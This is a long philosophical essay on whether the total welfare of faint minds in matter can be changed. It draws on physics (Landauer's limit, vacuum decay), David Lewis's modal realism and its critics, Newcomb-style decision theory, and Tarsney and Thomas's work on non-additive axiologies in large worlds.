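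Using energy to limit computation also has a technical problem. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designs a quantum system that performs any number of logical steps in about the minimum time needed to flip a single bit. The system's internal clock starts spread over about as many ticks as there are steps, rather than at one definite tick. The system's state then changes so gradually that it passes through only about three distinct states during the whole computation. Jordan concludes that a speed limit needs further assumptions, for example about how densely information can be packed. So even a fixed number of distinct states per second would not determine the number of operations.

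X could instead be the number of states available to a system, which determines how much information it can hold. This number depends heavily on how the matter is arranged. By Lloyd's estimates, a kilogram could hold about 10²⁵ bits if each atomic nucleus stored one, 2 × 10³¹ bits as a litre of radiation at over half a billion degrees, and 4 × 10¹⁶ bits as a black hole. In some theories of gravity, everything inside our cosmic horizon forms a closed system whose number of possible states depends only on constants of nature. Nobody could change that number, but because it is the number of possible states, it would be the same whether the universe contained ten billion people or none.

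### Erasing bits and producing entropy

Erasing information has a minimum cost in heat, known as Landauer's limit. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 carries k ln 2 of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting it to 0 removes that entropy from the memory, and since total entropy can't fall, something else must take it up. If that is an environment at temperature T, it has to absorb at least

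kT ln 2

of heat. At 300 K this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, and at 3 K it is 2.9 × 10⁻²³. One joule can therefore erase up to 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits in a warm room and 3.5 × 10²² in deep space.

If each erasure carried −10⁻²² units of welfare, a joule spent erasing bits at the limit would produce −0.035 units at 300 K and −3.5 at 3 K, so moving a computer into space could make M a hundred times worse for the same energy. A designer could also change M without moving the computer, by avoiding most erasures. Reversible computers keep enough information to run each step backwards, and in principle their logic has no minimum heat output. Two machines could therefore run the same program while one erases bits at every step and the other erases hardly any.

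*A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes the first experiment to verify the limit. The experimenters trapped a microscopic particle between two wells that stood for 0 and 1 and forced it into the same one wherever it began. The more slowly they did this, the closer the average heat came to kT ln 2. Some physicists still dispute the principle, and *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) collects their objections, including that information can in principle be erased without any net increase in entropy. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, argues that the principle is a direct consequence of the second law of thermodynamics. The dispute is about how much heat an erasure produces, and people decide how many bits their machines erase whichever side is right.

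Entropy production is a better candidate for something people can't change in the long run. Sunlight that falls on bare rock becomes heat, which the rock radiates into space. If the light falls on a solar panel that powers a computer, it also ends up as heat, and the total entropy produced is almost the same even though the computer has erased many bits. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, show that a closed store of energy can support only a limited number of erasures, one for each bit by which its entropy falls short of the maximum. Left alone, the store would produce the same entropy as it ran down. If X were all the entropy the universe will ever produce, people might only be choosing which processes produce it.

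Even this total isn't quite out of reach, because the universe is cooling. If a warm body with heat capacity C and temperature T₁ leaks its heat into space at temperature T₂, the entropy produced is

C(T₁/T₂ − 1 − ln(T₁/T₂)).

For a body ten times as hot as space this is 6.7C, and for one a hundred times as hot it is 94.4C. Insulating the first body until space was ten times colder would therefore make it produce 14 times as much entropy. Bennett and his co-authors use the same expression to work out when a civilisation should erase its bits. They think waiting helps only after the civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it.

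The table shows how warming a kilogram of rock from 3 K to 300 K affects each measure, and whether people could change the total for the universe. The figure for actual operations assumes that a rock follows Lloyd's rule that operations per bit rise in proportion to temperature.

| Measure | Effect of warming the rock | Total for the universe |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Up by about a trillionth | Almost fixed; depends slightly on how much matter becomes light |
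| Protons and neutrons | None | Fixed, apart from black holes and any decay |
| Photons | The rock emits far more | People change it constantly |
| Available states | More | People can change it, except for the number possible in a closed region |
| Maximum operations per second | Up by about a trillionth | As for energy |
| Actual operations per second | Up about 100-fold per bit | People can change it |
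| Bits one joule can erase at the rock's temperature | Down 100-fold | Depends on where and how people compute |
| Entropy produced | Some | Almost fixed in the end, unless people delay its production |

Physics therefore supports invariance, or something close to it, for energy, the maximum rate of operations, the number of protons and neutrons, and the entropy produced by the end of time. None of these distinguishes a brain from an equal mass of porridge. People can, however, change the measures that reflect what matter is doing, such as the number of operations actually performed or bits erased. Someone could still choose energy as X, but v would then have to be the same for every form of energy, and nobody has given a reason why it should be.

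### Stars, vacuum decay and more matter

Most of the interventions Tomasik imagines on Reducing Suffering would work by changing v. If the processes in the sun were more painful than those in asteroids, a civilisation could try to speed up the conversion of solar material into heavier elements. If dense stars contained less suffering than diffuse ones, it could favour dense stars. If energy were more painful than matter, it might slow nuclear fission. He doesn't claim to know that any of these conditions holds, and he calls working it out "almost an absurd task at present". He doubts that anyone could look after atoms one by one, since anything that policed an atom would itself have to contain many atoms.

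If an atom has 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's gross welfare, the whole Earth, with about 10⁵⁰ atoms, has 10⁻²⁰ of a person's. Even turning all the suffering in its atoms into happiness would achieve almost nothing. A civilisation would have to transform about 10⁷⁰ atoms, roughly the number in a hundred galaxies, to affect one person's worth of welfare. The earlier example, in which a clinic added a ten-millionth to the gross welfare in all matter, therefore gave the clinic far more influence than a real one has. A building of a thousand tonnes contains around 10³¹ atoms, so each atom would need about 10⁻³¹ of a person's gross welfare for the building's matter to have as much as one person. At that weight, the universe's hydrogen would have the gross welfare of 10⁴⁹ people.

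So M may be invariant in practice for today's decisions, because the weights are probably small and people handle little matter. No law of physics makes it invariant, though. The argument doesn't apply to a civilisation that could rebuild galaxies, and it fails for anyone who thinks an atom might matter 10⁻³¹ as much as a person.

Tomasik expects that changing how much physics exists would have a far greater effect than rearranging a fixed amount, and that increasing the amount is probably easier than reducing it. Within our universe, conservation of energy limits such changes. Particles can be made from light, but this uses up the light, so the amount of physics would rise if measured by the number of particles and stay the same if measured by energy. Creating new universes would avoid this limit, if that is possible.

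The most drastic change Tomasik considers is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a large enough disturbance could start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that grew at close to the speed of light and had different constants of nature inside. Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia calculated that space inside the bubble would soon collapse, which rules out life there. Tomasik thinks causing vacuum decay would be a very bad idea because it would destroy almost everything people value, but he mentions it to show that physics may allow interventions nobody has thought of. Triggering it would require collisions more than a million times as energetic as those in current accelerators, and natural collisions far beyond accelerator energies have already occurred many times without doing so.

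If vacuum decay is possible, it may happen anyway within billions of years. Causing it would then only bring it forward, but the timing could still affect M. Suppose M changes by −5 units a year under the present vacuum and not at all under the new one. Bringing the decay forward by a billion years would leave M 5 billion units higher, not counting the loss of everyone alive.

### After the last civilisation

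Tomasik's argument for taking physics seriously in the long run doesn't require atoms to matter much. He generously assumes that intelligent computing continues for 10²⁰⁰ years, by which time the last protons and neutrons should have decayed. Space would still contain vacuum energy, estimated at 10⁻⁹ joules per cubic metre, and on the usual picture it would keep producing short-lived "virtual" particles. He assumes this continues until a random fluctuation starts a new big bang, after roughly 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10⁵⁶ years. Dividing that number by 10²⁰⁰ only subtracts 200 from its exponent, which is negligible. Unless the weight of vacuum fluctuations is absurdly close to zero, they therefore contain practically all the welfare there will ever be.

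A civilisation's effect on M could be a tiny share of the total and still be larger than its effect on O, so invariance does not follow from the fact that almost all of M would lie in an era when nobody was left to influence it. If the civilisation found a way to change the vacuum permanently before it died out, its influence would also extend over that whole era. Tomasik therefore thinks that, for someone who cares about fundamental physics, most of the expected impact of intelligence may come from looking for such changes.

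Physicists disagree about whether anything happens in that era. In *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014) study the nearly empty, steadily expanding space that our universe is approaching. A detector there would register random thermal radiation, but a detector is an object out of equilibrium, and there won't be any in the far future. They argue that without one, the quantum state of each region settles down and stops changing, so no particles randomly appear over time and no Boltzmann brains (minds assembled by chance from random fluctuations) form.

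Tomasik summarises this as the proposal that vacuum fluctuations don't exist in such a space, which is slightly too strong. Boddy and her co-authors accept the vacuum fluctuations that cause the Casimir effect, a measurable attraction between metal plates, but they regard these as a permanent feature of a state in which nothing is happening. The consequences for M depend on what X measures. If X counts operations or changes of state, the settled vacuum has none, and Tomasik's enormous number is multiplied by zero. If X is total energy, the vacuum has as much per cubic metre as before, and his argument still holds. If X is energy above the lowest available state, which is the quantity in the Margolus–Levitin limit, X is again zero, provided that our vacuum is the lowest state.

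*Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015) accepts that its conclusion fails if the region inside a cosmic horizon is a closed system with a finite number of states. Such a system can't settle down for good. It must eventually return close to every state it has been in, so Boltzmann brains come back too. In such a universe no change that people make lasts for ever, and the long-run average of M probably depends very little on what they do.

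Tomasik also considers an argument for invariance based on the random intelligences in such a universe. On this argument, anything a superintelligence descended from humans could do to physics would happen anyway, because a superintelligence would eventually form by chance and do it. He gives two replies. First, an intelligence that acts now makes a difference for the astronomical number of years before the random one forms. Second, suppose there are at least two ways to change physics permanently, one that adds 1 unit of welfare a year and one that subtracts 1. A random intelligence is equally likely to choose either, so its expected effect is zero, while one that acted first could choose the better. It might also choose the worse, and that possibility makes Tomasik wary of publicity.

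The argument about random intelligences also depends on the fluctuations that Boddy and her co-authors deny. If they are right about our universe, no superintelligence will ever form out of empty space to repeat or reverse what people have done, so a civilisation that permanently changed the vacuum would be solely responsible for the change. On a measure that counts events, the change would not affect the vacuum's value, because nothing happens there. But if the measure counts the vacuum's energy, the vacuum would hold almost all the X there will ever be, and v would stay wherever that civilisation had left it.

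## If every experience exists whatever we do

Total welfare might be constant as a matter of logic, even though physics doesn't make it so. If strong pancomputationalism is true, and an experience exists whenever some interpretation of some system yields it, a single boulder is enough for every possible experience to exist. An anaesthetist who puts a patient to sleep would then remove no pain from the world, because the same pain would still exist in the boulder, in the operating table and, under a different mapping, in the sleeping brain.

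The claim that we cannot change total welfare requires equal counting, on which a contrived interpretation of a table's molecules counts as much as the natural interpretation of a brain. Even then, the total is constant only if each kind of experience counts once, however often it occurs. If each interpretation is a separate mind, people add minds whenever they switch on a machine, because the number of interpretations grows with the number of distinct states a system passes through. If each system instead has one unit of weight, divided equally among its interpretations, the total depends on how many systems there are.

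Counting by kinds is odd even without the boulder. Two patients with exactly the same toothache would count as one, so curing only one of them would achieve nothing. With the boulder, even curing both achieves nothing, and the clinic's lead of 20 over the library disappears, because everything the patients could feel exists somewhere anyway. O is then as constant as M, although the invariance argument was supposed to leave O unaffected.

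Philosophers have discussed a very similar predicament in detail, though about possible worlds instead of boulders.

### Adams's objection and Lewis's reply

David Lewis's modal realism is the view that every way a world could be is the way some world is, and that all these worlds are as real as ours. They aren't connected in space or time and can't affect one another. People in each world use the word "actual" for their own, much as people in each town use "here" for theirs. If you could have done something today but didn't, a double very like you does it in another world.

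In *Theories of Actuality* (1974), Robert Adams objects to David Lewis's modal realism by asking what is wrong with causing an evil if it will occur in some other world anyway when you refrain. Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, notes that Adams gave the point little more than a paragraph. On a philosophy forum, sordavie (2004) fills in the steps in *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism*. People try to choose good acts over bad ones to minimise the total amount of evil. If Lewis is right, every possible evil occurs in some world, so no choice raises or lowers the total. It would follow that there is no sense in caring how we act.

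Lewis replied in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), starting with self-interest. Someone who wants to live wants to live themselves, not just for somebody to live in some world. Cresswell compares a person who buys a lottery ticket, who knows that someone will win and wants to be the one. Lewis thought it futile to want the whole system of worlds to be a certain way, because the system couldn't have been different.

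Lewis also thought that moral aims are about ourselves and our own surroundings. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that Lewis called such aims "egocentric" in a broad sense that includes concern for one's family, country, or planet and its inhabitants. People who think of morality in terms of loyalty, honour, rights or duties have no reason to consider evils in other worlds. The objection troubles only a pure utilitarian who wants to maximise the sum of good across all the worlds, which nobody can change. Lewis was content to leave this utilitarian unsatisfied. "An ethics of our own world is quite universalistic enough", he wrote, and he thought that even this ethics betrayed our particular affections.

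One objection is that Lewis's own account of causation brings other worlds into his ethics. On that account, you caused a harm, roughly, if it doesn't occur in the most similar world where you act differently. So, sordavie argues, anyone who wants not to cause evil is concerned about what happens in other worlds. But you can consult another world without caring how people fare there. A patient who wonders whether a drug cured her might look at how many untreated patients recovered, even though she only wants to know what the drug did for her.

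Cresswell has a more serious doubt. People naturally want to win the lottery themselves, but it seems strange to say the same sort of thing about morality. When people discuss poverty in distant countries, someone often says that we are responsible only for our own, which is a substantive moral position that many people reject.

### Two drowning children

In 2003 Mark Heller argued that modal realism makes it permissible, in some cases, to let a child drown. In his example, Roz can easily row out and save a drowning girl called Righty, and nobody else can, so she must. Suppose, though, that on a distant planet Lisa is the only person who can save a girl called Lefty, and that Roz and Lisa are in identical mental states. Each woman's choice begins with an electron in her brain, and she will save the child if its spin turns up and won't otherwise. The laws of nature guarantee that the two electrons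 end up with opposite spins, so exactly one child will live. Heller thinks that Roz may then have no clear obligation to save Righty. He also thinks that modal realism puts everyone in Roz's position all the time, since whatever they choose, a double chooses the opposite.

Cresswell accepts nearly all of this but denies that it describes modal realism. Lewis meant his theory as an analysis of possibility, so "in some world, p" means exactly what "possibly p" means. To claim that your double saves the child is therefore to claim that you could have saved her, which hardly excuses letting her drown. If no double of yours saved her, you couldn't have saved her, and nobody could blame you.

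Cresswell borrows a test from the philosopher Fred Feldman to show that obligations survive. You ought to do something if some world open to you where you do it is better than every one where you don't. Some world in which Righty lives is better than any in which she drowns, so Roz ought to save her. The test compares how good the worlds are and would give the same result if they were only abstract descriptions.

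Cresswell adds that Adams's reasoning would also damage the more common view that only our world is concrete. Suppose someone says on a dry day that if it were raining, Ann should bring in the washing. This claim is about a merely possible world where it is raining. If Ann leaves the washing out in that world, there is another, equally unreal world where it is brought in. By Adams's reasoning, she has no obligation to bring it in, and no claim about what people ought to do in circumstances that don't actually occur could be true.

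Lewis can use this defence only if he can distinguish other possible worlds from remote, disconnected parts of the actual one. Cresswell allows that he may not be able to, but says that the theory would then already have failed as an account of possibility, regardless of any ethical objection. The philosopher Kristie Miller is more willing to let metaphysics affect ethics. She argues that the same ethical theory can make different actions right when combined with different metaphysical views, and cites Adams and Heller as an example.

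### Minds in the same brain

Lewis's reply fails for minds in rocks because they are in our world. Any agony in a boulder occurs on our planet, and even Lewis's broadly egocentric person may care about our planet's inhabitants.

Someone could draw the boundary more tightly. Lewis thought that people need not do the most good they can when it would go to strangers suitably separated from them, and nothing seems more separate from us than the minds in a wall. But Nolan reports that Lewis accepted consequentialism, the view that the best outcome decides what is right, as a limiting case. Nolan takes this to mean that honour and duty matter less when thousands or millions of innocent lives are at stake. Under equal counting, a single wall would contain far more than millions of minds.

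Limiting concern to one place doesn't solve the problem. Even if a surgeon cares only about the patient on the table and ignores every boulder on Earth, under equal counting the patient's brain also implements, under other mappings, a mind in bliss and a great many minds in worse pain. The surgeon has to say which of these minds is the patient. Everyone would pick the one whose pain makes the patient flinch and ask for morphine, but that puts one interpretation above the others.

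Cresswell's defence doesn't carry over directly either. He grants that Adams's conclusion about our obligations would follow if disconnected parts of the actual world contained every possibility, but he thinks that supposition is incredible. Yet anyone who believes in equal counting accepts something very like it, with the possibilities in ordinary objects instead of remote regions.

Feldman's test compares the worlds open to an agent. Suppose a modal realist thinks there are just two worlds, one worth +10 where a child lives and one worth −10 where she drowns. The sum across worlds is always 0, but the world where she lives is better, so by the test her rescuer ought to save her. Under equal counting, which counts each kind of experience once, both worlds open to the rescuer contain the same kinds of experience. They therefore have the same value, and the test never yields an obligation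 to help anybody.

Cresswell's idea can still be used. Suppose we learn that, under some mapping, a wall contains a mind in agony. The same would be true of any wall with as many distinct states, so we have learned nothing about this wall except how many states it has. We might as well have been told that such an agony is possible. A believer in equal counting could therefore mean one of two things by "the wall contains this agony". If it means only that the agony is possible, it gives no more reason for indifference than the possibility of murder does. If it means that someone is actually suffering, something about the wall must make it so, and every other wall has the same feature whatever its molecules are doing.

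### Taking both boxes

Scott Hill's *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem* (2022) defends Lewis differently, using a puzzle about prediction. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is almost always right has already put the million in the opaque box if they expected you to take it alone, and left it empty if they expected you to take both.

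People who take only the opaque box usually end up rich. Evidential decision theorists recommend doing so, because they choose the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theorists such as Lewis take both boxes, because the opaque box is already full or empty. If it is full, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, $1,000 instead of nothing. *Timeless Decision Theory* states the principle behind this, known as dominance. If you prefer A to B when X is true, and also when X is false, and your choice can't causally affect X, you should prefer A.

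Hill argues that a modal realist faces a variant of Newcomb's problem, and that if Lewis is right about which boxes to take, preventing an evil does make a difference. A simple example has two worlds, each with one drowning child. The table gives the total number of children saved across both worlds.

| | Your double saves a child | Your double lets a child drown |
|---|---|---|
| You save a child | 2 | 1 |
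| You let a child drown | 1 | 0 |

If your double always does the opposite of what you do, the 2 and the 0 never occur. You can be sure that exactly one child will live, just as someone who takes both boxes can be nearly sure of finding the opaque box empty. An evidential decision theorist who cares about both children equally will therefore be indifferent between the two acts. But your act has no causal influence on another world, so it can't change which column you are in. In each column, saving a child adds one to the total, so by dominance you should save the child in front of you. This holds even for the pure utilitarian, whom Lewis was content to disappoint. If neither woman's electron affects the other's, Roz should save Righty for the same reason.

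So indifference doesn't follow from the fact that the total will be 1 whatever you do. Roz might have known in advance that one child would live and still have been the reason that Righty lived.

The argument persuades only people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw*, Leslie (1991) imagines a universe whose other half contains his exact double. To kill a bird there, he only has to throw a stone at a bird here, because his double will throw one too. He calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it is as good as real causation for getting things done. If he is right, someone with a double who always does the opposite quasi-causes a drowning by saving a child, and the two cancel out.

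Some defenders of taking both boxes also reject the reasoning from dominance. Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* offers counterexamples to the causal dominance principle and instead supports taking both boxes with a principle that links rational choice to maximising actual value. Hill's conclusion could still be true, but Hill would need a different argument for how the table bears on the choice.

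### Choosing the interpretation afterwards

The columns of the table have to describe something that your act doesn't influence. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes a definition of this by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A state S is causally independent of the choice between A and B if

S would hold if you did A ⟺ S would hold if you did B.

The contents of the opaque box pass because your choice doesn't affect whether the million is there. Other worlds pass because they are causally isolated from us. A wall isn't isolated from us, but saving a child next to it has at most a trivial effect on its molecules, so a double in the wall might pass too, depending on when someone chooses the interpretation.

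Suppose you decide beforehand that if a certain molecule is in the left half of the wall at noon, the wall's agent saves a child, and if it is in the right half, the agent lets the child drown. At noon you act, and in this sense the wall's agent acts too. Its act is independent of yours, as Hill's argument requires, but there is no reason to expect it to do the opposite of what you do. The molecule's position is like an unrelated coin toss, which does not make it pointless to rescue a child.

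To get an agent that reliably does the opposite of what you do, you have to choose the interpretation after you act. If you saved the child, you read the molecule's position as "let the child drown". If you didn't, you read the same position as "saved the child". Let S be the state in which the wall's agent, under your chosen reading, lets a child drown. S would hold if you saved your child and wouldn't hold if you didn't, so it fails the definition. Yet you have done nothing to the wall, since the molecule would have been in the same place either way. Your act changes only which description you write down.

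An interpretation chosen afterwards can't take the place of the double in the Newcomb problem. The contents of the predictor's box were already fixed, and a modal realist's doubles act as they do whether or not anyone describes them. But no fact about the wall determines whether its agent saves or abandons the child until somebody supplies a rule for interpreting the wall.

On equal counting, every rule counts, so there is no need to choose one. The wall then contains an agent who saves the child and one who doesn't, whatever you do. This easily meets the definition, and the table has only one column. Saving your own child would still dominate if it added one to the total. But the rules that apply to the wall also apply to the child's brain, or to her body if she drowns, and under them she is always both safe and drowning, so rescuing her adds nothing. Hill's reply works for other worlds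 because they don't affect events in this one, but it can't work when the same matter contains both a mind and its opposite.

### Systems that carry out a choice

Tomasik discusses choice in an appendix on Reducing Suffering. Suppose engineers copy a person's brain into software and run one copy in a blue room and two in red rooms. No copy can see its room, and all three have the same inputs, so they will all make the same choice when each has to bet on its room's colour. Tomasik thinks it may be better for the person to think of "I" as all three copies together than as one of them picked at random. If each copy stakes a dollar at even odds, betting on red wins in two rooms and loses in one, for a total gain of $1, while betting on blue loses $1 in total.

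Under some interpretation, the same algorithm is also running in the walls. Tomasik doesn't think there is a right answer to whether the copies on the computers should identify with those in the walls, because what counts as "you" isn't a deep fact about the universe. On his view, you can count your wall as you to some small extent if you like. But he offers a practical reason to focus on the software. All three computers implement the algorithm robustly, so once it settles on red, they place the bet. Almost every copy in a wall that had matched the algorithm until then stops matching at the next step.

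Anyone can extend the mapping afterwards so that the wall still matches the algorithm, but Tomasik gives such mappings extraordinarily low weight. He adds that an algorithm could be content with joke interpretations of itself and pretend that the walls contain copies winning money whatever happens in the coloured rooms, in which case "it doesn't much matter what it chooses".

Tomasik compares this to the advice that you should act as if you weren't a Boltzmann brain, since a Boltzmann brain's molecules scatter almost at once and its choices have virtually no predictable effects. He guesses that the weight of a contrived mapping of his brain onto a wall should be similar in size to the chance, per unit time, that random particles would form that brain. He pictures a mapping as arrows that drift until they happen to point the right way. He says he hasn't worked this out rigorously.

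The practical reason concerns the wall's copies as agents, but the worry about rocks was that they contain victims. If a mind in a wall is in agony, its agony matters no less because the wall won't place bets for it. Someone could agree that only robust systems carry out choices and still think that every interpretation counts equally when we ask who benefits from those choices. The three computers would then place the bet, but each winning computer would also be a losing one under another mapping, and vice versa. If the two readings have equal weight, the gains and losses cancel, so each computer's result is $0 for either colour, and so is the total. The physical outcomes would still differ, but not in any way this person values.

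Betting on red is better only if the reading on which a computer has won, which fits what it does next, gets more weight than the reading on which it has lost. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, each winning room is worth 0.8 and each losing room −0.8, so betting on red is worth 1.6 − 0.8 = +0.8 and betting on blue −0.8. The difference shrinks as the weights get closer and disappears when they are equal. Equal weights would also cancel the agony of someone passing a kidney stone.

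If the weights depend on what the physical system does, choices matter again, but the total is no longer logically guaranteed to stay constant. These weights can also change when an engineer turns a block of silicon into a computer. Each faint mind in the block exists under some mapping, but that does not determine how much weight it has.

One could apply equal counting only to joke interpretations. Natural interpretations would be weighted by their robustness, and the joke interpretations would share the rest of a system's weight equally. Curing a toothache would then do some good, and rearranging a boulder's molecules would change nothing as long as the boulder went through the same number of distinct states. But this version needs a sharp line between the two kinds of interpretation, which Almond's self-encrypting mind makes hard to draw. M also wouldn't be constant, because a system that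 passes through only three distinct states can't run a mind that needs a thousand, so the average over its joke interpretations can differ from the average for a system that passes through a million. People could still change M by warming a rock so that it passes through more distinct states.

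## Does a fixed background drop out of the decision?

Warming a rock changes M so little that, for most decisions, people could treat M as constant. Whether they could then ignore it depends on how their theory of value combines the welfare of different minds.

On an additive theory they could, since a constant M leaves the clinic's lead over the library unchanged. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give such theories a common form. Let X be a population, X(w) the number of its members whose lifetime welfare is w, and f(w) the value that each of them contributes. Then, summing over all welfare levels,

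V(X) = Σ X(w) · f(w).

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by their total welfare, so f(w) = w. For critical-level utilitarianism, f(w) = w − c, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above the critical level c. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so their f rises more slowly as w increases.

All these theories are also separable, which Tarsney and Thomas define to mean that adding the same third population Z to both X and Y never changes which of them is better:

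X ≻ Y ⟺ X + Z ≻ Y + Z.

Here ≻ means "is better than", and X + Z is populations X and Z combined. Z is the background population, which exists whichever option we choose. With a separable theory, we can compare X with Y without knowing anything about Z.

The background can change in ways that matter even if its net welfare doesn't. If an action changed the welfare of two faint minds from +1 and −1 to +2 and −2, their net welfare would still be zero, but a prioritarian, or someone who counts suffering double, would think this made things worse. The rest of this section therefore assumes that the number of faint minds at each level of welfare is the same whatever anyone does. The minds themselves can differ, since Tarsney and Thomas define the background only by how many individuals are certain to exist at each level.

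### Taking an average

Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by their average welfare, so it isn't separable. A new person at welfare 5 raises the average of a population at 2 and lowers the average of a population at 8, even if the newcomer never meets any of them.

Suppose the background Z has |Z| members with an average welfare of c, and therefore a total of c|Z|. If we add a population X with |X| members and total welfare Tot(X), the average changes by

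(Tot(X) + c|Z|)/(|X| + |Z|) − c = (Tot(X) − c|X|)/(|X| + |Z|).

The top of the fraction on the right is the value that critical-level utilitarianism gives to X when the critical level is c. The bottom is almost the same for every option if Z is much larger than the populations we are choosing between. So whichever option critical-level utilitarianism ranks first also produces the highest average. Tarsney and Thomas call this convergence, and they work out how large the background must be. If V is the critical-level value and V(X) is greater than V(Y), average utilitarianism also prefers X once

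|Z| > (|X| · V(Y) − |Y| · V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y)).

In one example, 10¹⁰ people exist, all with a welfare of 1. We can either raise everybody to 2, or leave them as they are and create n new people at 1.5. Without a background population, average utilitarianism prefers raising everybody for every n, because that makes the average 2, while the average with the new people stays below 1.5.

Now add a background of 10²⁰ individuals whose average welfare is 0, and let n be 10¹². If we raise everybody, the total is 2 × 10¹⁰ and the average is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If we create the new people, the total is 10¹⁰ + 1.5 × 10¹² = 1.51 × 10¹², and the average is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Creating the new people is now better according to average utilitarianism, as it already was according to total utilitarianism. By the condition above, the smallest background that would have this effect is about 3.4 × 10⁹ individuals,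 fewer than half the people now alive.

If the happiness and suffering in matter cancel exactly, and faint minds count as members of the population in large enough numbers, an average utilitarian should choose like a total utilitarian. If they don't cancel, the critical level, above which adding a person counts as a gain, moves from zero to roughly the background average. With a background average of 1.6, each person added at 1.5 counts as a loss of 0.1, and average utilitarianism again favours raising everybody's welfare. With an average of −1, each person added at −0.5 counts as a gain of 0.5. Creating 10¹² people in mild misery then scores 5.2 × 10¹¹, against 3 × 10¹⁰ for doubling everybody's welfare. Average utilitarians therefore need to know whether M is positive, negative or zero, even if it is proved to be constant and nobody can change it.

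Even a background average of exactly zero may be unwelcome to people who rank populations by average welfare. Averaging is attractive partly because it avoids what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. But with 10²⁰ individuals at an average of zero in the background, averaging implies that adding 10¹¹ lives at 0.01 is better than adding a million lives at 100, because their total welfare is ten times as large. Tarsney and Thomas call this Repugnant Addition.

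The background also changes how much average utilitarians should give up to prevent human extinction. In another of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, 10¹⁰ people now live at a welfare of 1, and 10¹⁷ future people would live at 2 unless a catastrophe with a probability of one half prevents it. Without a background, each person alive should give up at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹ units of welfare to reduce that probability by 10⁻⁹. With 10²⁰ background lives at an average of zero, each should give up as much as 0.02, or 2% of their welfare.

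They also imagine someone exploiting this. Suppose everybody in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian, everybody in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian, and the two galaxies can only exchange messages. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small, bland lives with almost no welfare and send evidence of them to the Milky Way, where the averagists would then have to start maximising total welfare. If matter is full of faint minds whose welfare cancels, averagists already have to do this, even if nobody has manipulated them.

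### How many heads are there in a rock?

Average welfare depends on the number of individuals as well as the total, and it isn't obvious how many individuals there are in a rock. The earlier pebble has 0.015 of its weight on minds at −100, 0.005 on minds at +100 and the rest on computations without welfare, so its net welfare is −1. If the pebble counts as one individual, the average is −1. If each mind's weight counts as a fraction of an individual, the pebble contains 0.02 of an individual, and the average is −50. If the pebble contains two whole individuals whose welfare is scaled down by their weights, their welfare is −1.5 and +0.5, and the average is −0.5.

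A total utilitarian values each pebble at −1 in every case. But in a universe made mostly of such pebbles, an average utilitarian's critical level could be −1, −50 or −0.5, depending on how many minds each pebble counts as. If it were −50, adding a life at −40 would be an improvement. Tomasik's formula doesn't determine which figure is right, because it uses only the product of weight and value. If the background's welfare cancelled exactly, all three averages would be zero, but the number of minds would still determine whether the background was large enough to matter.

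Tarsney and Thomas discuss fractional headcounts because most of their background consists of animals. They estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and one might object that a mouse shouldn't count as a whole individual. If it counts as a fiftieth, a mouse with a welfare of 10 adds 1/50 to the number of individuals at that level. In a seminar with the same title as their paper, *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds*, Tarsney explains that an averagist would then divide total welfare by the sum of these fractions. He and Thomas doubt that counting some animals for less is compatible with impartiality, but they also reply that it makes little difference, because the headcount is still about 10¹³ after weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons.

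That second reply doesn't carry over to faint minds, because their weights have no comparable lower limit. Suppose each of the 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms counts as 10⁻⁷⁰ of a head. The total is then 10¹⁰ heads, which is enough to affect the example above but negligible beside the animals, so the animals would set the critical level. At 10⁻⁶⁰ of a head per atom, the total is 10²⁰, and the atoms would set it. If each atom had only the weight of a million-bit joke interpretation, the total would be practically zero.

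Treating weights as probabilities that a mind exists raises a further difficulty. Suppose, ignoring the animals, that an averagist thinks matter is equally likely to contain no individuals or 10²⁰ individuals with an average welfare of zero. If it contains none, raising everybody to 2 gives an average about 0.5 higher than creating the 10¹² new people. If it contains 10²⁰, creating the new people gives an average about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ higher. Someone who maximises expected average welfare will therefore raise everybody unless the chance that matter is empty is below about three in a hundred million. The possibility of a small population dominates the calculation because each person makes a much bigger difference to the average in a small population.

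This doesn't contradict the convergence result, which Tarsney and Thomas extend to risky choices only when a sufficiently large background is certain to exist. They also mention another averagist rule, which divides expected total welfare by the expected number of individuals. In the example, the expected number is about 5 × 10¹⁹ for both options, so this rule clearly favors creating the new people. An averagist who is unsure about faint minds has to choose between these rules before deciding.

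### Two balanced backgrounds for an egalitarian

Egalitarian theories depend on more than the background's size and average. One of the theories that Tarsney and Thomas consider takes total welfare and subtracts a penalty for inequality. The penalty is the number of individuals times the average gap in welfare between any two of them, times a constant α between 0 and ½ that says how much inequality matters. When a newcomer at welfare w joins a very large background D, the value of the world changes by about

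f(w) = w − 2α · (average gap between w and the members of D) + α · (average gap within D).

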